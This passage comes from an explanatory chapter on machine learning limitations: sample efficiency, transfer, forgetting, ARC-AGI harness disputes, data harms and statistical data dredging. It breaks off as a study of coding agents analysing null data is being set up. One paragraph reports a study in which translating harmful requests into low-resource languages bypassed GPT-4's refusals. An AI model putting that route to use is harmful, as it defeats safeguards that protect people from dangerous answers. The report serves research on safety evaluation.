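- Machine learning systems have low *sample efficiency*: they need far more examples than people do to reach a given level of skill.
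- Their skills show poor *transfer*, so a small change in the task can make a skill useless.
- They are bad at *continual learning*, which means taking in new information during use without losing old skills.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a current chatbot needed trillions of words of training text, and its conversations with users normally don't change its parameters, but it can do many tasks that its developers never planned.

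### Sample efficiency

Large language models learn from far more words than children do. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organise a competition called the BabyLM Challenge, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or over 110,000 times the child's total.

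The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability. Llama 3's training text covered law, medicine and computer code, which few 13-year-olds have studied. Children also see and touch the things that people talk about, and evolution has shaped their brains for learning. The first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, limited entrants to 100 million words of training text. Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words, although the tests emphasised grammar and entrants could train on the same text many times. Grammar apparently requires much less text than broad factual knowledge.

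Adding more data also brings diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that when data was the limiting factor, a language model's loss was roughly proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss takes almost 1,500 times as much data. Later researchers revised the formula but still found that improvement was slow.

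A model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in training. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of many trivia questions. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when they had around ten relevant documents and over 55% when they had around 10,000. To test whether rare facts were simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues also removed some documents and retrained a smaller model, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

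A rare group of people gets less accurate predictions partly because the program has fewer examples to learn from. In the skin classifier example, suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 training photographs show light skin and 1,000 show dark skin, and that one mole in ten is malignant in each group. There are then 900 malignant moles on light skin and 100 on dark skin. If 60% of malignant moles have an irregular border, the standard error of an estimate of that share is 1.6 percentage points from the 900 cases and 4.9 points from the 100. The program's other estimates about malignant moles are likewise about three times as uncertain for dark skin as for light skin.

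The other reason is that training minimises the average loss, to which the larger group contributes more. Suppose the best value of a parameter w is 0 for light skin and 1 for dark skin, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. The average loss is

0.9w² + 0.1(w − 1)²,

which is lowest at w = 0.1. The loss is then 0.01 for light skin and 0.81 for dark skin. Collecting ten times as many photographs in the same proportions would reduce the sampling error but leave this compromise unchanged. If the developer gives both groups equal weight, w moves to 0.5 and each group has a loss of 0.25, so patients with light skin get worse predictions than before. A larger network can avoid the compromise by learning separate rules, but it then has only 1,000 photographs from which to learn the rule for dark skin.

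### Transfer to altered tasks

A well-known experiment on transfer used Breakout, an early video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, then a leading program for learning games by trial and error, on a standard layout. They then raised the paddle by a few pixels and had A3C play without further training. It averaged 0.60 when it received only the screen image and 11.10 when it also received labels for the objects in it. The researchers' own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects, scored 41.42 with the raised paddle and 36.33 on the standard layout.

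A3C learned which action to take for each arrangement of the screen. The researchers believed it had not learned that its actions move the paddle and that the paddle moves the ball, which is true wherever the paddle is. When they removed the bricks and launched three balls to juggle, A3C averaged −39.35 without labels and −17.52 with them, while their system averaged −0.11.

The size of A3C's drop is unknown because Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on the standard layout after training. Its scores also varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of about 20 points on the raised-paddle version without labels. The researchers all worked for Vicarious, which built the competing system. That system also needed a ready-made list of objects. The researchers averaged only the best two of A3C's five training attempts, which favoured A3C.

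In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI independently found the same kind of problem when they trained programs on computer-generated levels of a platform game. Programs trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Training on more varied levels helped the programs handle new ones, but they needed far more variety than a person would.

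Language models can also fail to transfer a fact from one wording to another. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right 33% of the time, presumably because few texts introduce a parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, before the celebrity. Models could usually use a fact in either direction if it appeared in the prompt, so the limitation lay in what they had stored during training. It may be smaller in current models.

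Newer evidence on transfer comes from robotics. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test released in November 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in scenes with a different room layout and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine.

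The warehouse result suggests good transfer, since the models had not seen those layouts. The laundry result is harder to interpret because the researchers found that the models had persistent trouble grasping objects. The models may have failed in the practice scenes too and had no skill to transfer. Measuring transfer properly requires scores from both the familiar and the changed scenes, a comparison that is also missing for A3C.

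### Catastrophic forgetting in two weights

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new task. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that it happens because training on the new task changes weights that were important for the old one. (A weight is a parameter that multiplies an input.) A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Let the losses be

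- task A: (w₁ − 1)²
- task B: (w₁ + w₂)²

After training on A, the network is at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), with a loss of 0 on A and 1 on B. Training then continues on B alone. Because B's loss depends only on the sum of the weights, each step lowers both by the same amount, and training stops when the sum reaches zero, at (0.5, −0.5). B's loss is then 0, but A's loss has risen to (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25.

The network could have learned task B without losing task A. Every point where w₂ = −w₁ solves B, and one of them, (1, −1), also solves A. Training did not reach that point because B's loss does not penalise moving w₁ away from 1. If the developer adds a penalty of (w₁ − 1)² to B's loss, the total reaches its minimum of 0 at (1, −1), and the network learns B without forgetting A.

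This is the idea behind Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*. For a network with many weights, training on B minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much performance on A depends on weight i. *EWGN* (2025) compares the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to A. The paper also explains that large networks have more weights than they need, so many different settings perform equally well, and one that solves B probably lies close to the one that solves A.

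In the example, F₁ is positive and F₂ is zero, because A's loss doesn't depend on w₂. Penalizing changes to both weights equally would not have worked. Adding (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² to B's loss puts the minimum at about (0.67, −0.33), where each task has a loss of 0.11 and neither is solved.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that shares the original paper's title, tested elastic weight consolidation on series of tasks with handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels differently in one series and rotated the digits in another. The method greatly reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, but the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. The two-weight network suggests why learning was less efficient. If a stiff spring holds w₁ in place, only w₂ can move, so B's loss initially falls half as fast.

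No penalty can help when the tasks conflict. If a third task has the loss (w₁ + 1)², its loss is lowest when w₁ is −1, while A's is lowest when w₁ is 1, so no value of w₁ is best for both. Real conflicting tasks may require extra weights or an input that identifies the current task. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review of the field, calls the method promising but notes open questions about its theory and how widely it applies.

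A simpler remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. KataGo's developer did much the same by making positions with rings only a small share of the training games. This remedy requires the old data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep and which someone adapting another company's model usually never had.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this *loss of plasticity* in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and more fully in *Nature* in 2024. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two types of ImageNet photographs. They measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower the score. Accuracy was as high as 89% on an early task but only 77% on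 the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves.

One cause is that some units of the network stop responding. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If training pushes the sum far below zero for every input, the output is always 0, and slightly changing the unit's weights doesn't affect the loss. Training then stops adjusting those weights, so the unit stays inactive. Researchers have also proposed other causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) builds on literature that includes explanations based on dormant units and on the curvature of the loss.

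Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly replaces a small number of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's current answers. The method kept accuracy high throughout their series of tasks. But it can worsen forgetting if a unit that is useless for the current task was important for an old one. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) therefore proposes one method for both problems, which makes small changes to useful weights and larger, partly random changes to the others.

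Developers can avoid both forgetting and loss of plasticity by training a new network from random weights on the old and new data together. This may take an afternoon for a mole classifier, but it is extremely expensive for a large language model, so developers of large models have strong reasons to look for alternatives.

### Adapting language models without starting again

The easiest way to teach a language model a task is to put examples in the prompt. A user can list five customer complaints with the department that handled each, then add a sixth, and the model will usually name a sensible department for it. This is called *in-context learning*. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the new information exists only in the text it is processing.

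In-context learning can work with very few examples. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit in this kind of test came from the translated sentences and hardly any from the grammatical explanations, so the model evidently did not use the book as a linguist would.

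A model loses what it learns from a prompt once that text is gone. Prompts also have a maximum length, and processing a long one takes more computation. Retrieval, which vendors tried as a remedy for invented citations, gets around the length limit by adding only relevant passages to the prompt. If a company corrects its refund policy in the morning, its chatbot can follow the correction that afternoon. But retrieval is better at supplying facts than skills, and it fails if the search misses the right document or finds an outdated version.

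*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of new examples. What the model learns is permanent, but forgetting becomes a problem again. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general questions it had previously answered. Its score on these questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and by 11% with their own method, which taught the model the same amount of new knowledge. Their method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only those that the new facts activate much more than ordinary text does. Like elastic weight consolidation, it protects the parameters on which other knowledge depends.

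The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on its own answers, caused less forgetting than training on sample answers, even when both taught the new task equally well. They found that the model forgot more the further its answers on the new task moved from its original ones. In January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues combined this finding with in-context learning. They put a worked example in the prompt to improve the model's performance, then trained the same model to give similar answers without the example. This preserved more of its old skills than ordinary fine-tuning did.

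These are research results on limited sets of tasks, and developers still mostly improve chatbots by releasing new versions. Chatbot memory features usually save notes about a user and insert them into later prompts, which is a form of retrieval. Caution is another reason to keep parameters fixed during use, since a model that changed every night would need retesting every day.

### ARC-AGI

The best-known test of learning from few examples is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet, then a Google engineer, introduced in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a program that plays chess well after millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, for example that the largest shape changes colour. The solver must infer the rule and apply it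 to another grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised solutions should help little.

Larger language models helped little at first. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20%, and the best systems in early 2024 scored about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. The highest score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. That December, OpenAI presented results for o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports that o3 scored nearly 76% with limited computation and passed the human baseline of 85% with much more. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice tasks.

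In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts, but ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems had reached only single-digit percentages. The winning team from the 2024 competition scored 53.5% on the first version but 3% on the second, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site. Its method had clearly depended on features of the old tasks.

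In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that, under tight limits on computation, the best scored 24%. Many of the stronger systems used a *refinement loop*, in which a program proposes a solution to a task, checks it against the example pairs and revises it. Commercial models using far more computation soon scored much higher, and by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%.

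ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / program's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a program needs 20, the program gets 25%. The number of human actions comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels count for more.

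People solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The scoring formula somewhat understates how well the models did in these first results, since a program that completed every level but took ten times as many actions as a person would also score 1%. But other evidence also suggests poor transfer. With a control program that people had written for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

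Scores then rose quickly, and people began to dispute what they measured. A language model can play only through a *harness*, software that passes it the state of the game, carries out its chosen action and determines how much earlier text it can see. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the model's difficulty to the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game anew at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

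Chollet distinguished between harnesses that someone has designed for the benchmark, which he ruled out, and general settings that any customer can use, which he accepted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the foundation therefore tested it in two ways. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that the foundation has not made public:

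| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% mainly reflects how much of its own earlier work the model could still see. It is not a gain in ability over time, because the model is the same in both columns. Astra could evidently discover the rules of nearly all the games, but its notes in the Standard harness often did not preserve what it needed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning effort still gave a better result than the Standard harness with maximum effort. It also criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The comparable figure is 62.7%, still an eightfold increase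 within two months.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's scores to heavy optimisation of prompts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI with the full range of human abilities. The gap is weak support for this criticism, because the foundation's description of the adapter mentions memory features but no hints about the games. A person playing a new game also remembers what she was thinking a minute earlier. The foundation still has reason to keep the Standard harness, both to compare models fairly and because it believes that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Astra's score of 62.7% suggests that it could not yet do this reliably.

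Neither score shows continual learning. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so whatever it learned about a game was in the record of that game. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, but this was still strong evidence of fast learning within a game. The scores are weak evidence of sample efficiency over the model's whole history, because Astra had an enormous amount of pretraining and may have practised on similar games, while the people were members of the public whom the foundation had not selected for experience with puzzles.

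There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, was trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's designer considered this consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

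By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness used for each score, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that it may be either of the two. Several smaller or open models remained far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can do well on the grid puzzles and still do poorly on the games.

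Skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games does not guarantee better performance elsewhere either. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53 on an index of coding ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and that users complained of repeated steps and odd questions during long tasks. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most other situations lack.

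Still, the ARC-AGI results are strong evidence against the claim that these systems cannot learn a new task from a few examples. The best models now can, at least for small, self-contained tasks. The scores do not measure how much data is needed to build such a model or whether it can learn permanently afterwards. They also do not settle whether new architectures are needed. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) offers modest evidence on that question by describing a program without neural networks that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

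### Harms from scarce and outdated data

Developers have little training text for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and the resulting errors can be serious. In 2018 Reuters reported that a Burmese post on Facebook had called for the killing of all "kalars", a slur for Muslims, in Myanmar. Facebook's tool translated it into English as a sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. The company had few staff who could read Burmese at the time, and staff who relied on the tool could not have recognised the post as incitement. Facebook switched off Burmese translation after the report. Nobody has traced a particular attack to the mistranslation, and understaffing probably mattered more than the software, but the violence against Myanmar's Rohingya minority was severe.

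In 2023, the news organisation Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim because her written application didn't match her interviews. She had said she went through a certain event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. A human translator who reviewed the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

Scarce data can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to GPT-4. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation produced a harmful answer, compared with about 1% in English. The model had learned enough Zulu to understand many requests, but its training to refuse them did not fully transfer from English. Developers have since had time to correct this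 weakness, so the figures may not hold for current models.

The COVID-19 pandemic made many models out of date at the same time. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether a shop would have an item in stock. In March 2020 shoppers began to buy toilet paper and flour in unusual quantities, and the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, according to *Fortune*. The company's engineers then trained the model on a shorter period of recent data. This let it adapt faster but gave it fewer examples to learn from, so its predictions could be noisier when shopping habits were stable.

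A study of 24 American hospitals found that daily alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the increase was probably justified, because the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital judged so many of the alerts to be spurious that it switched the model off in April 2020. Retraining could not have helped in the first weeks, because the hospital did not yet have data from enough COVID-19 patients.

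## Data dredging: finding patterns by searching too often

Anyone who searches plentiful data long enough will find patterns that exist only by chance. *Data dredging*, also called p-hacking, means searching data for many possible patterns and reporting those that look significant without correcting for the number tested.

Marcus and Davis's fourth risk, blind data dredging, covers both chance patterns and real associations that reflect social bias. Unlike a real association, a chance pattern tends to disappear when somebody collects new data from the same source.

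Many discoveries begin with someone searching data for patterns. A doctor who notices in old records that patients on a certain drug rarely get migraines has a hypothesis worth testing. She is dredging if she checked 50 drugs and publishes this result as though this drug were the only one she had examined. Dredging differs from overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training set, because an analyst can dredge with even the simplest models if she tries enough of them. It also differs from fraud, which involves invented or altered data. A dredger's data are real, each of her calculations may be correct, and she may sincerely believe the result.

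### The chance of a false positive

A statistical test usually starts from a *null hypothesis*, for example that coffee drinkers get migraines as often as other people. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, a limit called the significance level, α.

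If the null hypothesis is true, a single test has a probability α of giving a false positive and 1 − α of avoiding one. With m independent tests of true null hypotheses, the probability of avoiding a false positive every time is (1 − α)^m. The probability of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100. An analyst who compares two outcomes at five points in time, separately for men and women, has already run 20 tests.

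Real tests often overlap. For example, a person with high earnings in June probably has high earnings in December too. This kind of overlap usually makes the true probability lower than the formula gives. The probability cannot exceed m × α, no matter how the tests are related. The *Bonferroni correction* uses this limit and requires each p-value to be at most α/m.

Suppose researchers test ten foods for an association with migraine and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/10 = 0.005.

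| Rank (k) | p-value | Significant without correction | Significant with Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg limit (0.05 × k/10) | Significant with Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | Yes | No | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | Yes | No | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | Yes | No | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | Yes | No | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.07 to 0.82 | No | No | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

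Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, but it also misses many real effects. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. Their procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below its limit, αk/m, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In the table the fourth p-value is below its limit, so the third counts as significant too, even though it slightly exceeds its own.

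Both corrections work only if m counts every test the researchers ran. If they had tested 100 foods and the other 90 had p-values above 0.05, the Bonferroni limit would be 0.0005 and neither method would accept any of the ten, even though the data on those ten foods would be the same.

### Choosing the best of many models

Machine learning developers run a similar search when they try many models and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a developer scores 100 models on 1,000 cases each, every model is truly 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model will score about 83% on these cases but about 80% on new ones.

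Trying even more models adds little, since the best of 10,000 such models would score about 85%. Models that learn from the same data also tend to fail on the same cases, so chance raises the best score less. A larger test set reduces the problem further. With 10,000 test cases, the best of the 100 models would score only about 81%.

The usual precaution is to choose among models on a separate *validation set* and use the test set only once, at the end. Public benchmarks make this difficult, because thousands of developers see their scores on the same test and try again. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new ones, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested the models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

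The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If repeated use of the test had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most earlier scores. Luck also explains too little of the drop. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 pictures, so if 10,000 models all had a true accuracy of 76%, the best would gain only about 0.7 points by chance. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the new pictures, which made the new test harder. About 3.6 points remained unexplained.

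The ImageNet result is good evidence that a large test set can stay reliable through years of reuse, but it is less reassuring about leaderboards where developers choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers to the same question. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that the site had let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level.

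Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the scores differed by 17 points. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and argued that votes cast after a model's release correct a lucky initial score. This is a fair reply about the long-run ranking, but a company can announce the lucky score on the day of release.

### Leakage and contamination

Test scores can also be too high because of *leakage*, which occurs when training or model selection uses information that would be unavailable in real use. Suppose some of the hospital's 12,000 skin photographs show the same mole from different angles. A random split will put some of these near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. If 30% of the test photographs have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the program is right on 99% of those and 86% of the rest, its measured accuracy is 0.3 × 0.99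 + 0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 90%. The better estimate of its accuracy on new patients is 86%. The hospital can prevent this leakage by splitting the data by patient instead of by photograph.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, examined leakage in research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, and revised the count to 294 in the version published in *Patterns* in 2023. These counts don't show how common leakage is, because they include only errors that other researchers had already found. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined papers in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

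Epic's first sepsis model had a related fault because it relied on antibiotic orders. Using these orders improves a model's score in a test on old records, but a doctor who needs an early warning has usually not ordered antibiotics yet.

For language models, the main form of leakage is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training text. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from open-source projects. A model must fix the code, and tests then check the fix. The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have read the answer during pretraining. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems, and it said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

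The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, so the net error is unknown. The two faults can also combine, because a test that accepts only one particular repair will pass a model that has memorized that repair and fail a model that works out a different correct solution.

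### Formulaic papers from a health survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the results. The 2021–2023 survey contains more than 700 variables, which form about 245,000 possible pairs. If no two variables were related, a program that tested every pair at the 5% level would still find about 12,000 statistically significant associations.

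*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024 that link a single factor in this survey to a single health condition. Researchers published about four of these papers a year up to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024.

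Depression was the condition studied most often, in 28 papers that each reported a significant association. Suchak and colleagues treated these as 28 tests of a single question and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are related. Only 13 associations stayed significant. The associations with vitamin D (original p-value 0.032) and a Mediterranean diet (0.039) were among those that did not.

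The count of 13 depends on the choice of method. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept all 28, because the largest p-value, 0.044, is below its limit of 0.05. But that result would be falsely reassuring, because journals prefer significant results and the list leaves out any tests that found nothing. Nobody knows how many tests researchers really ran, but if they ran 100 and the other 72 were not significant, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg would also keep 13. Suchak and colleagues also point out that many associations in their collection remained significant and could interest other scientists.

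Many papers also used only part of the available data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the years for which NHANES had relevant data. Two of these papers examined the measure's association with diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the survey had data for 1999–2020. An analyst may have good reasons to drop some years, but if she gives none, readers cannot tell whether she tried several periods and kept the one that gave a significant result.

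Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and *paper mills*, businesses that produce manuscripts for paying clients, caused much of the growth, but they did not measure how many of the papers involved either. ChatGPT cannot explain the first jump, from about four papers a year to 33 in 2022, because OpenAI released it at the end of November that year. Free software packages that automatically download and analyse NHANES data are a more likely contributor. Language models may well have contributed to the later growth.

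Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, followed up by counting NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as another paper. They found 411 between January 2021 and July 2025. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. To test whether AI could help produce such papers, the researchers used language models to rewrite three published studies. Each rewrite took about two hours and stayed below the warning thresholds of a leading plagiarism detector. The test shows that AI can help produce such papers, but not how many of the 411 were produced that way.

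When several papers repeat a weak finding, a reader who counts papers or citations can mistake it for a strong one. According to Maupin and colleagues, one careful analysis of NHANES data found that the association between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. Three simpler papers reported the association without that adjustment, and together they had 30 citations, while the careful analysis had two.

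Correcting for multiple tests within each paper would not fully solve this problem. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, observe that if many teams analyse one public dataset, each can correct for its own tests while nobody corrects for the total. If 100 teams each keep their chance of a false positive at 5%, about five can still be expected to publish one.

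In very large samples, even a small difference can produce a tiny p-value, and no correction for repeated testing removes this problem. For two equal groups with n people in total, the test statistic is roughly d√n/2, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Yoo and Ioannidis simulated a small difference of d = 0.15. With 100 people, the statistic is about 0.75, which is far from significant. With 9,000, it is about 7.1, and the p-value is around one in a trillion. The difference is real and equally small in both cases. A tiny p-value from a huge dataset can therefore result from the sample size rather than a large effect, so Yoo and Ioannidis advise researchers to judge the size of an effect against the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

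A more useful way to search such a survey is to test every association and publish all the results. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* (Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai, 2026) covers 619 indicators of exposures, such as diet and pollutants, and 305 bodily measurements from ten waves of NHANES. This gives up to 188,795 pairs, for which a Bonferroni limit would be about 0.00000026. NHANES recruits new participants for every wave, so the researchers could also check whether an association recurred in different people. An analyst who picks only a few years loses that check.

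### AI agents as data analysts

A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs. It can do dozens of analyses in the time a person needs for one, and the user may see only the last. A survey in February and March 2026 found that 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used such agents.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when there is no effect to find. They simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They then asked an agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and encouraged it to explore the data. An analyst who runs a single planned test on such data should get a significant result about 5% of the time.

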